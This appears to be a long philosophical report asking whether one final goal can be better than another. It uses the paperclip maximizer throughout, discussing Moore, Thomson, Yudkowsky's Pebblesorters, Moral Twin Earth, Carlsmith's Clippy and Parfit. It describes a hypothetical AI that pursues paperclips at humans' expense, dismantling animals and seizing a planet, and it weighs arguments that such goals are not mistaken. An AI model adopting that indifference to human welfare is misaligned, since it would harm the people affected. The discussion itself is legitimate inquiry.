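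| End | Probability if the agent preserves ecosystems | Probability if the agent makes paperclips | "Preserving ecosystems is a better goal" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trillion paperclips exist in 2500 | 0.01 | 0.95 | False |
| The Amazon rainforest is standing in 2500 | 0.80 | 0.001 | True |
| No animal is in pain in 2500 | 0 | 0.95 | False |

In the third row, the maximizer ranks higher because it has probably taken all the animals apart by then. Kind people might well want no animals to be in pain, but few would accept this verdict, because they also want animals to exist. We can't tell how a standard will rank two goals just by noticing that it sounds humane.

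All three verdicts are as objective as the probabilities, and the maximizer could agree with every one of them. But they don't help us choose an end. If the end is the thing that an agent pursues for its own sake, that thing will do very well, since any outcome is certain to occur given that it occurs. (On this account, people who have different ends in mind may not even be disagreeing, which its critics count against it.)

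Finlay can say that speakers leave the end unstated because their hearers can usually guess it. That is plausible for a toaster, and often for a goal. A conservationist who argues with a paperclip manufacturer probably has an end in mind, such as clean rivers or her grandchildren's lives. But she might accept every number in the table, and any others we added, and still want to know whether the rainforest is worth more than the paperclips. She may deny that she means "relative to some end".

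### Goodness that isn't relative to anything

G. E. Moore would have taken her literally. In *Principia Ethica* (1903), he argued that some things are good in a sense that isn't relative to any end or person, and that we can't define this kind of goodness in other terms. He asked his readers to imagine two worlds that nobody has ever seen or could ever see, one as beautiful as possible and the other a heap of filth. Moore thought it better that the beautiful one exist. If we replace the filth with paperclips, his comparison is nearly the conservationist's question, but without any people.

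Not everyone shares Moore's judgement about the two worlds. Those who do may be imagining how the worlds would look, which reintroduces a spectator.

Thomson objected that there is no such property as goodness for the two worlds to differ in. She imagines showing Smith her pet mice, and he says of the largest, "That's big!" Jones, who has seen a museum display about the sizes of animals, points to the same mouse as an example of something small. Both may be right, because Smith meant that it was big for a mouse and Jones that it was small for an animal. Likewise, Alfred may be good when we are choosing a tennis team and bad when we are choosing a chess team, and a grocer who points to a melon and says "That one's good" means that it is a good melon.

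She admits that an adjective can have both uses. A famous novelist who is also a physicist need not be a famous physicist, but he can still be simply famous, which means well known. So she asks what "simply good" could mean when a philosopher says that knowledge or pleasure is good. Perhaps it means that we ought to promote it, other things being equal, but then she wonders why the philosopher doesn't just say so. Perhaps it means good in some respect, but everything is good in some respect, since even the worst thing you can think of is good for use as an example in discussing this very claim. The only other meaning she finds is plain goodness, which she thinks does not exist.

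She drops the first suggestion too quickly. She objects that these philosophers want goodness to explain why we ought to promote knowledge, so they must mean more than that we ought to promote it. But the conservationist could accept the plainer wording and ask which goal agents ought to pursue, other things being equal, instead of which goal is better. If the word "good" has been causing the trouble, this wording avoids it and still gives the conservationist most of what she wanted.

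Moore may not have needed the property that Thomson attacks. Miles Tucker, in *Simply Good*, calls it "generic goodness", the property that good toasters, good tennis players and all other good things are supposed to share, and agrees that no such property exists. But Tucker points out that in a second preface to his book, Moore insisted that "good" commonly stands for several different things and that he was concerned only with intrinsic goodness, which depends only on a thing's own nature. A toaster's usefulness depends on there being bread and people who want toast, so it isn't intrinsic goodness. This reading of Moore seems right, though it leaves open whether anything has intrinsic goodness.

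Pigden gives an example where the noun doesn't seem to supply the standard. A nuclear missile may be a very good missile, in that it flies far and hits its target, and someone may still think it evil. That person isn't calling it a bad missile, and doesn't seem to be calling it a bad artifact either, because "artifact" either supplies no standard, like "event", or suggests efficiency, and the missile is efficient. Geach had complained that only philosophers use "good" without a noun behind it. Pigden answers with *1066 and All That*, a comic history of England in which Good Kings are quite often Bad Men and all sorts of events are Good Things, which is funny because history teachers really talked like that.

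To explain how one word can have both uses, Pigden defines a good X as one that is or does, to a high or satisfactory degree, what Xs are "supposed, or required, to be or do". Something is simply good if it meets the requirements on things in general. Usually these are somebody's requirements, as when financiers welcome a coup that suits them. Finlay could say much the same about ends, but he and Pigden disagree about Moore's use of "good", in which the requirements belong to nobody. Pigden finds the idea of such requirements intelligible but doesn't believe that any exist. He is an error theorist, so he thinks moral judgements ascribe properties that don't exist and are therefore mostly false. On his view, if the conservationist means "better" in Moore's way, she makes sense but is mistaken, and so would the maximizer be if it claimed that paperclips were better in that way.

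### Good for someone

"Better" can also mean better for someone. Preserving ecosystems is better for nearly everyone, though good conservation may be bad for a particular deer. It is harder to say whether preserving them would be better for the maximizer. If an agent's good consists in getting what it wants, the maximizer is normally better off with paperclips. If its good consists in enjoyment and it can't enjoy anything, neither goal is good for it. What is good for an agent can also differ from what it pursues, since smoking may be bad for someone who wants nothing more than a cigarette.

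Richard Kraut argued in *Against Absolute Goodness* (2011) that we need the notion of something being good for someone, but can do without Moore's notion of absolute goodness. Suppose that walking in a forest is good for a woman who lives nearby. On Kraut's view, that is already a reason to keep the forest. If her walks were also good absolutely, that would be a second reason, but it is hard to see what it would add. Kraut considers various cases where people might think they need absolute goodness, including biodiversity and the extinction of humanity, and concludes that they don't need it in any of them.

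Rowland, in *Reasons as the Unity among the Varieties of Goodness*, defends absolute goodness by arguing that we should not treat people who believe in it as conceptually confused without a compelling argument. That is a fair answer to Geach, but less so to Kraut, whose main complaint is that the notion serves no purpose, which could be true even if it makes sense.

A case from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* suggests a use for the idea of absolute goodness. In it, we use up the earth's resources, and this choice changes who meets whom, so that after three centuries nobody alive would have existed if we had conserved. Their lives are worth living, but poorer than the lives other people would have had. Our choice was not worse for them, because otherwise they would never have existed, and it was not worse for the people who were never born. Most people still think it was worse. Kraut could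 reply that we are comparing how much good each life contains for the person living it, and that neither outcome has to be good absolutely. But this comparison still ranks one outcome above the other even though it is better for nobody in particular, which is much of what Moore's defenders wanted.

### Whether an objective function is a standard

The maximizer's utility function ranks outcomes, so it is a standard in the same weak sense that alphabetical order is. But a utility function may only describe what something does. We could describe a river as minimizing its height above the sea, but we don't think it has made a mistake if it ends up in a mountain lake. Economists sometimes build a person's utility function from her choices. If they revised it to fit every new choice, it could never show that she had chosen badly.

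Unlike a river, a paperclip maximizer can fall short of its goal and correct itself. If it discovers that it has been collecting staples instead of paperclips, it stops. It treats the number of paperclips as a standard for its actions, whether or not we value paperclips.

In *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, Aleks Knoks and Marija Slavkovik (2026) apply this idea to reinforcement learning. In this method, a machine tries actions, receives numerical rewards and learns a policy, which is a rule for what to do in each situation. Textbooks often describe such a machine as pursuing its own reward. Knoks and Slavkovik suggest that if we take this description at face value, the reward function can represent the machine's self-interest. An action is good for the machine if its reward is positive and bad for it if its reward is negative. But an action with a negative reward may still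 be right if it belongs to the policy that earns the most overall, just as paying for a train ticket may be part of a profitable trip. The machine may not have learned the best policy, so the reward function does more than describe the machine's behaviour.

Knoks and Slavkovik say that the standard comes from the function together with an implicit call to maximize. The call is necessary because numbers alone don't determine whether more or less is better. In golf, for example, the lowest score wins. The maximizer is built to want more paperclips, but a bystander can agree about how many there are and have no reason to want more.

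According to Knoks and Slavkovik, morality is a separate domain and needs its own function. They discuss a model by Abel and colleagues (2016), in which a machine is unsure whether it is ethical to bake people a cake or to kill three of them. A "true ethical utility function" gives killing a reward of 3 in one state and baking a reward of 1 in the other. The best policy is to ask which state it is in and act accordingly. Knoks and Slavkovik observe that, by this function, killing the three people is the morally best thing to do in the first state, and they call the moral theory very odd. It is odd, but they can't have learned that from the function, because killing scores well by it. They must be judging the function by some other standard, even though it is called "ethical".

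The paperclip count, too, can rank both goals and actions, but nobody other than the maximizer has to accept the ranking. People who judge the maximizer as a product may use a different standard. In Yudkowsky's version of the story, its makers wanted something else, so to them it is a faulty machine, however many paperclips it makes. A stationery firm that had ordered it might be pleased with it at first.

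### What the grammar leaves open

The comparison with "big" may help Moore more than it helps Geach. Although "big" needs a noun, "bigger" often doesn't. We can say that an elephant is bigger than a mouse without asking "bigger as a what?", because animals of every kind have sizes we can compare. So an adjective can be attributive while its comparative ranks things of different kinds. If outcomes differed in worth as animals differ in size, a forest could be better than a heap of paperclips even though nothing was simply good.

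"This toaster is better than that opera" sounds odd, which suggests that no single scale covers everything we call good. There could still be a single scale for outcomes, or for final goals. If there were several, we would have to say which one we meant, just as we would when asking whether a long thin snake is bigger than a short fat pig. Geach and Thomson have shown that someone who says "better" must have some standard in mind, but they have not shown that all standards are equally good.

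The word "legal" also needs something to complete it, because an act is legal only under some system of law. A driver may turn right at a red light in most of California but not, as a rule, in Paris. If the police stop him in Paris, he can't avoid the fine by saying that "legal" is a relative term and he meant Californian law. French law applies to him because he is in France, which he couldn't have learned from the meaning of "legal". Those who believe that one standard for final goals applies to the paperclip maximizer have to say what makes it apply, as being in France makes French law apply to the driver, and those who believe that all such standards are equal have to show that nothing makes any one of them apply.

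## The pebble sorters: judging another's goal by one's own values

Yudkowsky thinks that when humans ask which goal is better, "better" already refers to a particular standard, made of things such as life and happiness, and that a universe of paperclips does badly by it. He led up to this account in 2008 with a story about a species that sorts pebbles.

The Pebblesorters care only about whether heaps of pebbles are correct. Their philosophers hold that sorting pebbles is the only good reason to eat, mate or work. They can't explain what makes a heap correct, but they agree about small heaps. Three thousand years ago, a leader called Biko declared a heap of 91 pebbles correct, and his admirers built many more. Over the centuries, educated sorters came to feel that 91 was wrong. They eventually scattered all these heaps, including Biko's original, which was made of 91 different gems. Later,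 two countries fought a nuclear war over heaps of 1,957. It ended when a philosopher displayed a heap of 103 pebbles beside a heap of 19, and even the side that favoured 1,957 conceded.

Yudkowsky leaves readers to notice that the correct heaps are those with a prime number of pebbles. A prime is a whole number greater than 1 that is divisible only by 1 and itself.

| Pebbles in the heap | Ways to divide it into equal rows | Correct? |
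|---|---|---|
| 7 | None | Yes |
| 8 | 2 × 4 | No |
| 91 | 7 × 13 | No |
| 103 | None | Yes |
| 1,957 | 19 × 103 | No |

The philosopher had in effect given a proof, since anybody can lay out 1,957 pebbles in 19 rows of 103. Before the war, someone who knew about primes could have settled the matter with eight divisions, trying each prime from 2 up to 19, the first that divides 1,957 evenly.

Some sorters, the Heap Relativists, deny that opinion about heaps has made any progress. They say it was once fashionable to build heaps of 91 and later fashionable to condemn them, and they take the quarrels over large heaps as proof that nothing makes a heap really incorrect. Sextus Empiricus, an ancient sceptic, argued similarly about ethics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021), he observed that one person thinks good what another thinks bad, and concluded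 that nothing is good or bad by nature. The Heap Relativists are wrong about heaps, at least, because 91 was divisible by 7 even when heaps of 91 were in fashion. Arguments from disagreement are not obviously stronger in ethics. In *How is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism?*, David Enoch (2008) examined several and concluded that some clearly fail, while others pose a challenge that we have no reason to think moral realists cannot meet.

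The sorters then start to build artificial intelligences. The Heap Relativists warn that the machines may decide to build heaps of 8, and that they would be no more right or wrong than the sorters. Most sorters find the warning absurd. They are sure that a mind the size of a planet would see at a glance that 8 is incorrect. They think that if Biko had built a machine to make heaps of 91, it would have noticed the mistake as it grew smarter and rewritten its goal to favour 101 or 103.

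Lindenfors had the same hope for the paperclip maximizer, and the story makes it look naive. A machine might easily work out that 91 is 7 × 13, and even that the sorters dislike such numbers, without sharing that dislike. Human readers can also tell which heaps are correct, but we don't build them.

The Heap Relativists predicted that the machines might build heaps of 8, and judged that the machines would be no more wrong than anyone else. Yudkowsky accepts the prediction but rejects the judgement. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares, a fellow writer on the risks of AI, tell a similar story about aliens who care how many stones their nests contain. In the passage after the story, which a reader quotes in *IABIED misc discussion thread*, they write that most alien species, if given what they liked best, would probably not choose homes with a large prime number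 of stones. They think this is as safe a bet as that a given lottery ticket will lose. A Heap Relativist could agree with the whole passage, because it concerns only the prediction. Yudkowsky explains why he rejects the judgement in the essays he wrote around the original story.

### What "better" means in a human mouth

Yudkowsky gives the sorters their own vocabulary by putting "p-" in front of our words. Dividing a heap of 38 pebbles into two heaps of 19 is p-right, and music is p-pointless because it sorts nothing. He thinks people and Pebblesorters could agree on these judgments, because "better" and "p-better" refer to different things. Both could say that sorting pebbles is p-important but not important, and that the sorters are p-better than we are, while we are better than they are. He says he sides with the human view because it is right, not because it is human.

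Yudkowsky explained what he meant by "right" more fully in a 2012 essay, starting with the simpler word "fair". Three people find a pie in the woods at the same moment, and one of them, Zaire, wants all of it. Yudkowsky says that a third each is fair, because "fair" means something to do with equal division, and applying that idea to three people and a pie gives a third each. Zaire may never accept this, but "fair" doesn't mean "whatever everyone agrees to call fair", since that definition would leave people with nothing to agree about.

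"Better" is more complicated, but Yudkowsky thinks it works the same way. It refers to a standard that includes life, consciousness, happiness, knowledge, beauty and much else, weighed against each other in ways nobody can write down completely. By this standard, a living world is better than a heap of paperclips, and he regards that as a logical fact, like the fact that 91 is not prime. The paperclip maximizer could work this out, but it chooses by another standard, which a living world does not meet at all. Yudkowsky invents words such as "clippy" for that standard.

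The standard also stays the same when people's values change. If a drug made everyone on earth love only paperclips, they might still use the word "better", but they would use it for worlds with more paperclips. Before anyone takes the drug, we can ask whether paperclips would then be better than forests. The answer is no, because we are asking in our present language. Similarly, if people halved the length of the metre, the Eiffel Tower would measure about 660 of the new metres, but it wouldn't have grown. Yudkowsky can therefore say that paperclips would be the worse goal even if everyone preferred them.

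Ordinary relativists disagree. They hold that a goal is better or worse only by the values of some person or group, and that no group's values rank above another's. The table compares their verdicts with his.

| Claim | Ordinary relativism | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
| Preserving ecosystems is a better goal than making paperclips | True by human values, false by the maximizer's | True |
| The maximizer ought to go on making paperclips | True by the maximizer's values | False |
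| If everyone came to love paperclips, making them would be the better goal | True by the values people would then have | False |

The second row also separates him from subjectivists, who would call that claim true. He seems closer to moral realism, because on his account life would be better than paperclips whatever anyone valued. Yet he has denied being a realist, partly because of how he defined the word. In that discussion, he took realism to be the belief that some facts would motivate any mind that knew them. He thinks there are no such facts, and that if "good" had to refer to one, nothing would be good.

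In *LessWrong on morality and logic*, the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci (2013) objected to the comparison with logic. He thinks that morality rests on contingent facts about human beings, and so can't be purely a matter of logic. Yudkowsky can accept much of this. The Pebblesorters may have come to care about primes through an accident of sexual selection, but 91 would have been divisible by 7 in any case. Likewise, the history of our species may explain why we have a word for life and happiness rather than for paperclips, but that history isn't what makes life better than paperclips. Pigliucci's objection does show, however, that our standard didn't come from logic. If our history had gone differently, we would have asked a different question and reached a different answer, just as logically.

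### How people can be wrong about it

Yudkowsky argued that people can be mistaken about what is better even if "better" stands for a standard they already have. His example was Bob, who believes that abortion is wrong. One critic had assumed that if Bob's values prohibit abortion, Bob can read this off from them. Yudkowsky replied that people have no such access to what their own values imply. Similarly, one Turing machine, a very simple kind of imaginary computer, can be described completely with six internal states and two symbols, but nobody could tell by glancing at the description that it prints more than 10<sup>1439</sup> ones before it stops.

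Bob might be wrong about what a fetus can feel. He might never have heard an argument that would change his mind. He might believe that he has discounted the influence of his religious upbringing when it still determines his conclusion, or he might wrongly hold that scripture settles moral questions. In each case his values, correctly worked out, could permit what he condemns. They could also prohibit it, and the person who disagrees with him could be the one who is mistaken. The Pebblesorters who admired 91 were wrong in a similar way. They still cared about correct heaps, but they had misjudged which heaps were correct.

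This gives Yudkowsky's account an advantage over cruder theories on which "right" means "what I approve of". The account also depends on the large assumption that human beings share a standard, or nearly do. He argues that even a psychopath shares one with the rest of us if, fully informed, he would choose to take a pill that made him care about others. Perhaps most people would converge in this way. But nobody has carried out the correction, and people who began with different religions and temperaments might finish it with different lists. To the extent that they did, "better" would refer to different standards when different people used it.

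In the discussion thread *[SEQ RERUN] The Bedrock of Morality*, readers disagreed about how much Yudkowsky was claiming. One took him to mean only that the sorters' morality is "h-inferior", or inferior by human standards. Another replied that saying "h-right" is like saying "h-Boston" to remind people that humans named the city. The second reader seems to have understood him better, because on Yudkowsky's account "inferior" already means "h-inferior" and the prefix adds nothing.

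Yudkowsky may still be wrong about what "good" means. Someone who says that paperclips are a worse goal may intend a claim that doesn't depend on which species is speaking. Pigden, as an error theorist, would say that people do intend this and are mistaken. Yudkowsky considered that option and rejected it. If the ordinary meaning of "good" includes a requirement that nothing can meet, he would rather drop the requirement than stop calling happiness good. That is a sensible policy for someone who wants to keep using the word, but it is as much a decision about how to use it as a discovery about what it meant.

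### Whether people and the maximizer disagree

A Londoner who says that people play football with a round ball doesn't contradict a Chicagoan who says they don't, because they mean different sports. Similarly, if we mean something different by "better" than the maximizer means by its nearest word, a person who ranks ecosystems above paperclips doesn't seem to contradict a maximizer that ranks them the other way. Many philosophers think any theory with this result is mistaken.

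R. M. Hare gave an early version of the argument in *The Language of Morals* (1952). A missionary lands on an island of cannibals and learns from his grammar book that their most general word of praise happens to sound like the English word "good". He uses it for people who are meek and gentle, while the islanders use it for people who are bold and collect more scalps than average. If the word only described the qualities each group praises, it would mean something like "gentle" when he said it and "rich in scalps" when they did. When he called a man with no scalps good, they could reply that the man was indeed gentle, and there would be no disagreement. But they would understand that he was praising someone they despised. Hare concluded that people use the word mainly to commend, even when they commend different things.

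Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons used a more elaborate case in a series of papers that began with *New Wave Moral Realism Meets Moral Twin Earth* (1991). They borrowed the setting from Hilary Putnam's *The Meaning of 'Meaning'* (1975). Putnam imagined a planet exactly like ours except that the clear liquid in its rivers and taps is a different compound, XYZ, instead of H<sub>2</sub>O. The inhabitants call it "water". Most philosophers agree with Putnam that their word refers to XYZ and ours to H<sub>2</sub>O. If a visitor from Earth said "This isn't water" and a local said "Yes, it is", they would both be right, and once they had done some chemistry they would see that they didn't disagree.

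Some moral realists had hoped to explain moral words in the same way. Richard Boyd, in *How to Be a Moral Realist* (1988), proposed that "good" refers to whatever natural property regulates our use of the word, much as H<sub>2</sub>O regulates our use of "water". To test this, Horgan and Timmons supposed that on earth the property concerns good consequences, so that our corrected moral judgements tend to follow a consequentialist theory. They then imagined a Moral Twin Earth where people use "good" and "right" as we do, to decide how to act, to settle what matters most and to criticize each other. These people feel guilt more readily than we do and sympathy less readily, and their corrected judgements follow a theory about duties instead. On Boyd's proposal, their word "right" refers to a different property from ours.

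In the last step, the two peoples meet. We say it is right to break a promise to save five strangers from injury, and they say it isn't. If the case were like Putnam's, both sides would drop the dispute once they learned what regulated each word. Horgan and Timmons think it obvious that this wouldn't happen. We would think we were arguing about what is right, and we would be happy to translate their word as "right". Horgan and Timmons conclude that moral words don't refer the way "water" does.

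Although Yudkowsky does not share Boyd's theory of reference, he has the same problem, because he too holds that speakers with different standards are talking about different subjects.

#### Accepting that there is no disagreement

He accepts the result for the maximizer. When a paperclip maximizer and a pencil maximizer do different things, he writes, they are not disagreeing about anything, either with each other or with us. The maximizer can believe everything we believe, including that paperclips are worse in our sense. He would resist the result for Hare's islanders, who are human. He calls it extreme to say that there is nothing to argue about with another human being. The islanders might give up collecting scalps if they knew more and had heard better arguments. If so, they are mistaken about a standard they share with the missionary.

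This reply doesn't help with Moral Twin Earth, where Horgan and Timmons stipulate that the difference survives correction. Yudkowsky has to say that two peoples who blame each other for breaking promises aren't disagreeing, which is hard to believe. Denying a disagreement is much easier to accept in the paperclip case. The maximizer has no practice of blame or apology, so its "better" is more like a trader's "profitable", and a monk who thinks a deal is wicked isn't contradicting a trader who thinks it will make money. Someone can find Moral Twin Earth persuasive and still feel little inclination to say that the maximizer has a false opinion about ethics.

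Janice Dowell, in *The Metaethical Insignificance of Moral Twin Earth* (2016), doubts that our reactions to such cases provide much evidence. Speaking English makes us reliable about what English words mean, but not obviously about what words mean in the language of an imaginary people with a different psychology.

#### Disagreement in attitude or plan

Another view is that people and the maximizer disagree in what they want rather than in what they believe. Charles Stevenson, in *The Emotive Meaning of Ethical Terms* (1937), described a couple in which one wants to spend the evening at the cinema and the other wants to hear a symphony. They may agree on all the facts about both, but they still disagree in an ordinary sense, because each wants something the other opposes. People and the maximizer disagree in this way about what should happen to the world's iron, whatever each means by "better".

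Wanting incompatible things isn't always disagreement, though. Two thirsty travellers may both reach for the last bottle of water, each thinking the other is right to do so. Allan Gibbard's *Thinking How to Live* (2003) offers a way to distinguish this kind of rivalry from disagreement. It treats a judgement about what someone ought to do as a plan for what to do if one were in that person's exact situation, including having that person's desires. Each traveller plans to reach for the bottle in either position, so their plans agree. But if I plan to leave the forests standing even if I were in the maximizer's position, with its powers and its love of paperclips, then I do disagree with the maximizer.

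Some people will find that plan hard to form, since it means deciding what to do if they wanted only paperclips. Suppose they manage it. The maximizer has a contrary plan for what to do if it were one of us. Gibbard can say that one of the plans is mistaken, and he will say it is the maximizer's, but in saying so he is expressing a plan of his own. This establishes the disagreement Horgan and Timmons wanted, but it doesn't give an undecided onlooker any way to tell who is right.

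#### One property behind both words

Realists who want the two peoples' beliefs to contradict each other need both words to refer to the same thing. Billy Dunaway and Tristram McPherson (2016), in *Reference Magnetism as a Solution to the Moral Twin Earth Problem*, develop an idea of David Lewis's that might allow this. Suppose something is "grue" if it is green and examined before the year 2100, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald that people have ever called green is also grue, so our use of the word "green" fits both properties. But we plainly mean green. Lewis's explanation was that green is the more natural property, one that marks a real similarity between things, and that our words tend to refer to such properties even when our use would fit others equally well.

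If one moral property stands out from the rest as green does from grue, the word "right" might refer to it on both earths, even though the two peoples apply the word differently. They would then be disagreeing about the same thing, and at least one of them would be wrong.

This may work for Moral Twin Earth, where the two uses overlap a good deal. I doubt that it could be stretched to the maximizer. On Lewis's view, what a word refers to depends on how well a property fits the word's use as well as on how natural the property is. The number of paperclips fits the maximizer's use of its word perfectly. A moral property would have to be attractive enough to capture a word whose user has never once applied it for moral reasons. One would also have to show that some moral property stands out in this way, which is close to what the whole dispute is about. (Philosophers have also asked whether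 anything could make one such concept the right one to use instead of its rivals.)

### The empty planet

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith raises a different objection. He imagines that you and the maximizer, which he calls Clippy, reach an empty planet at the same time. You want to turn the planet into a utopia, and Clippy wants to turn it into paperclips. Neither of you will divide it, trade or live side by side, so you fight. On the views he has in mind, someone who didn't take either side's values for granted would see no difference between this fight and one between Clippy and Staply, a machine that maximizes staples.

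Carlsmith calls these views subjectivist, using the term more broadly than this report has so far, to include accounts like Yudkowsky's. On such views, Clippy can answer each claim you make for your values with a counterpart for its own. You can say that your word "good" refers permanently to joy and love, so that joy would still be good even if you came to prefer paperclips. Clippy can say that its word "clippy" refers permanently to paperclips, even if someone reprogrammed it to prefer joy. If you object that Clippy is not the kind of being that does what is right, it can reply that you are not the kind that does what is clippy.

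Yudkowsky could grant all of this and ask why it matters, since the two speeches have the same form but one is for happiness and the other for paperclips. A reader in the discussion of his essay compared this with evidence. Suppose a being believes whatever it sees written in yellow, and call what convinces it "y-evidence". It can defend y-evidence by pointing to a yellow sign saying that yellow signs are reliable, just as we defend our ways of reasoning by reasoning. We don't conclude that evidence and y-evidence are equally good.

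The comparison holds only up to a point, because the believer in yellow signs will fail by its own standards. If someone paints "This bridge is safe" in yellow on a rotten bridge, the believer will cross it and fall into the river, which it didn't want. Clippy's standard never works against Clippy in this way. If Clippy takes over the planet, it gets its paperclips and has nothing to regret. The symmetry between its values and ours is therefore deeper than the symmetry between yellow signs and evidence.

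It still doesn't follow that the two goals are equally good, since calling them equal would also require a standard. Carlsmith says only that the universe favors no one's goals, not that it makes them equal.

### Telling cruel men to stop

Carlsmith is troubled most by something the symmetry seems to leave out. He imagines finding a group of bored men beating a homeless man in an alley for fun. He would want to say "Stop", and he tries to work out what he would be doing by saying it. He would feel that he was speaking for something beyond his own will, and that it was not up to the men whether it applied to them. He would not just be telling them that he or their victim wanted them to stop, or threatening them, or pointing out that they would act differently if they understood themselves better.

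A subjectivist once told Carlsmith that the Nazis were wrong because they really wanted security and were pursuing it in a very confused way. Carlsmith doubts that our condemnation should depend on anything so contingent, and a perfectly coherent sadist, such as the philosophers' Caligula, would escape it. He also thinks that pointing out someone's mistake is the wrong kind of response. He uses a distinction between counsel and command that goes back to Hobbes and that he takes from Stephen Darwall (*The Second-Person Standpoint*, 2006). If someone is standing on your foot, you can advise him that he would achieve more of what he values by moving. You can also tell him to get off, and normally you are entitled to. If Bob refuses a cancer treatment that he would later be glad of, he may be making a far worse mistake than the man on your foot, but you can't order him to accept it.

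The objection from the alley is less of a problem for Yudkowsky than for the subjectivist who worried about the Nazis' confusion. On Yudkowsky's account, the beating is wrong whatever the men care about, so he can say "This is wrong" without knowing their deeper wishes. But he can't claim that the word will matter to a listener with different values. To Clippy, "This is wrong" would be a true statement about a standard that Clippy doesn't use.

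Carlsmith then notices that objective values might not help either. Suppose the universe did favour one standard, the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. You could correctly tell the men in the alley that they were failing to maximize pleasure, but this sounds like advice again. Being objectively right about what is valuable doesn't by itself entitle you to demand something of somebody. If he is right, his argument doesn't count against subjectivism in particular, since many realists also need to explain where that entitlement comes from.

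He suggests that cooperation might fill part of it. Agents who want very different things, even paperclips and pleasure, have strong reasons to commit to norms that let each pursue its own ends without destroying the others. Someone who tells the men to stop would be speaking on behalf of those norms and treating the men, however badly they are behaving, as members of a community that ought to follow them. One of his readers offered a simpler explanation. If an exact copy of you shouted "Stop!" while you were mixing chemicals, you would stop, because you would assume she had a reason you would share. Most people share enough values for a stranger's "Stop!" to work in the same way, at least until they start to wonder why no explanation is coming.

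The reader's account may well describe what happens in alleys, but on that account the command has no authority over an agent that shares none of our values. Carlsmith's suggestion does better, because a maximizer that needs partners has reasons to keep agreements, though one strong enough to take the planet without help may have none. Even where the norms apply, they govern how agents treat each other and don't rank their goals. They might require you and Clippy to take half the planet each. They would then protect Clippy's half as firmly as yours, and nobody could use them to show that paperclips were the worse goal. Carlsmith also admits that the suggestion doesn't capture his reaction to the beating, which feels to him more like God roaring in anger.

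Yudkowsky's account gives clear answers to two of the three questions about external standards. There is a standard other than paperclips by which the maximizer's goal is worse, and it has far more content than alphabetical order. This standard would not motivate the maximizer, which can apply it correctly and still go on making paperclips. Whether the standard is privileged is harder to say. In our sense of "ought", the maximizer ought to follow it whether or not it cares, so strictly by the definition the standard has authority. But in the maximizer's corresponding sense, we ought to be making paperclips, and the paperclip count has the same kind of authority over us. Yudkowsky would readily say that it is really better to go by "better" than by "clippy", but the maximizer would just as readily say that it is really clippier to go by "clippy".

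## Caligula and the man indifferent to Tuesdays: reasons that hold for every agent

The paperclip maximizer has no childhood or friends, and perhaps no feelings, so it may be too alien for us to judge whether its goal is mistaken or merely different from ours. Philosophers have imagined two people who raise the same problem in a more familiar form.

In *Morality as Consistency in Living* (1999), Allan Gibbard described an "ideally coherent Caligula", named after the Roman emperor, who wants only to make other people suffer as much as possible. He knows what his victims feel, his aims never conflict, and he would keep them however long he reflected. Sharon Street's *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) discusses the case and calls such characters ideally coherent eccentrics.

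The man indifferent to Tuesdays is Parfit's invention. He cares about his future pains and pleasures in the usual way, except that he never cares about those that will come on a Tuesday. He would choose a very painful operation next Tuesday over a much milder one next Wednesday. He knows that the Tuesday operation will hurt more and that he will be the one in pain. He also knows that Tuesday is just part of a conventional calendar, with a name taken from a false religion. When Tuesday arrives, he minds the pain as much as anyone would.

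Neither man has to be wrong about any fact. Caligula is always consistent. The man indifferent to Tuesdays is consistent on any given day, although on Tuesday he will wish he had chosen differently on Monday. If something is still wrong with what they want, then some standard for goals has authority over people who don't care about it, and it might have authority over the paperclip maximizer too.

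### Parfit's argument from agony

Parfit thought that the man who ignores Tuesdays is irrational, because the fact that agony will come on a Tuesday is no reason to prefer it. In *On What Matters* (2011), he turned this thought into an argument against subjectivism, which has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Everyone has a reason now to avoid future agony, whatever they now want.
2. If subjectivism is true, someone who doesn't care about his future agony, and would still not care after learning the facts and thinking clearly, may have no such reason.
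3. So subjectivism is false.

Sobel (2011) notes in *Parfit's Case against Subjectivism* that this argument is the only one of Parfit's three against subjectivism that Parfit called decisive. Sobel also explains why it is harder to resist than the older complaint that subjectivists can't give everyone a reason to be moral. Many subjectivists accept that some people have no such reason, but it is much harder to accept that someone has no reason to avoid agony next week.

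Parfit did not try to prove the first premise from anything more basic. According to Farnam Street's *Does Anything Matter*, he held that we can see that we have a reason to avoid future agony, just as we can see that 1 + 1 = 2.

He also conceded a good deal to the other side. He loved cold showers, but he did not think it irrational to hate them, or to be unable to bear squeaking chalk. In his view, the bad thing is having a sensation we dislike, not the sensation itself, and we need no reason to dislike it. Rational criticism begins with our desires about such states, for example when someone who must suffer one of two pains prefers the worse one. Even that preference may be defensible if the person wants to toughen himself or do penance.

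Sobel uses these concessions against the argument. Disliking a sensation is at least very similar to wanting it to stop, and the person who has the sensation knows exactly what it is like. Subjectivists already give most weight to well-informed desires, so they have good grounds for counting these dislikes. If they count a person's future dislikes as well as his present ones, the man who ignores Tuesdays does have a reason to choose Wednesday. Parfit assumed that subjectivists can count only what someone wants now, or would want now after deliberating. Sobel calls this a surprisingly narrow understanding of their view.

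This seems a good reply on behalf of the man who ignores Tuesdays, but it doesn't help Caligula's victims or the maximizer's. The table shows, for three views, whether each agent has a reason to prevent the pain in question.

| Agent and pain | Only present desires count, corrected for error | The agent's future likes and dislikes also count | Agony gives everyone a reason to prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
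| The man's own pain next Tuesday | No | Yes | Yes |
| The pain of Caligula's victim | No | No | Yes |
| The pain of a person in the maximizer's way | No | No | Yes |

### Whether agony counts against paperclips

Suppose the maximizer can make one more paperclip by pulling a wire out of a machine, but this will leave a man in agony for a day. The man has a reason to want the wire left alone. Parfit needs to say that agony gives reasons to agents other than the sufferer, including an agent that may never have felt anything, to show that the maximizer has a reason to leave the wire alone too. He must add that this reason outweighs any reasons to make the paperclip if he is to show that the maximizer ought to leave the wire alone.

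*Reasons and Persons* leaves the first of these steps open, saying that a lack of concern for other people, "though deplorable, may not be irrational". Its clearest examples of irrational concern involve arbitrary lines. One is a man who gives generously to flood victims within a mile of his home but cares little about those a mile and a quarter away. The maximizer draws no such line, because it cares about nobody at any distance. By this test, a machine that cared only about paperclips within a mile of its factory would be more open to criticism than one that wanted to fill the galaxy with them.

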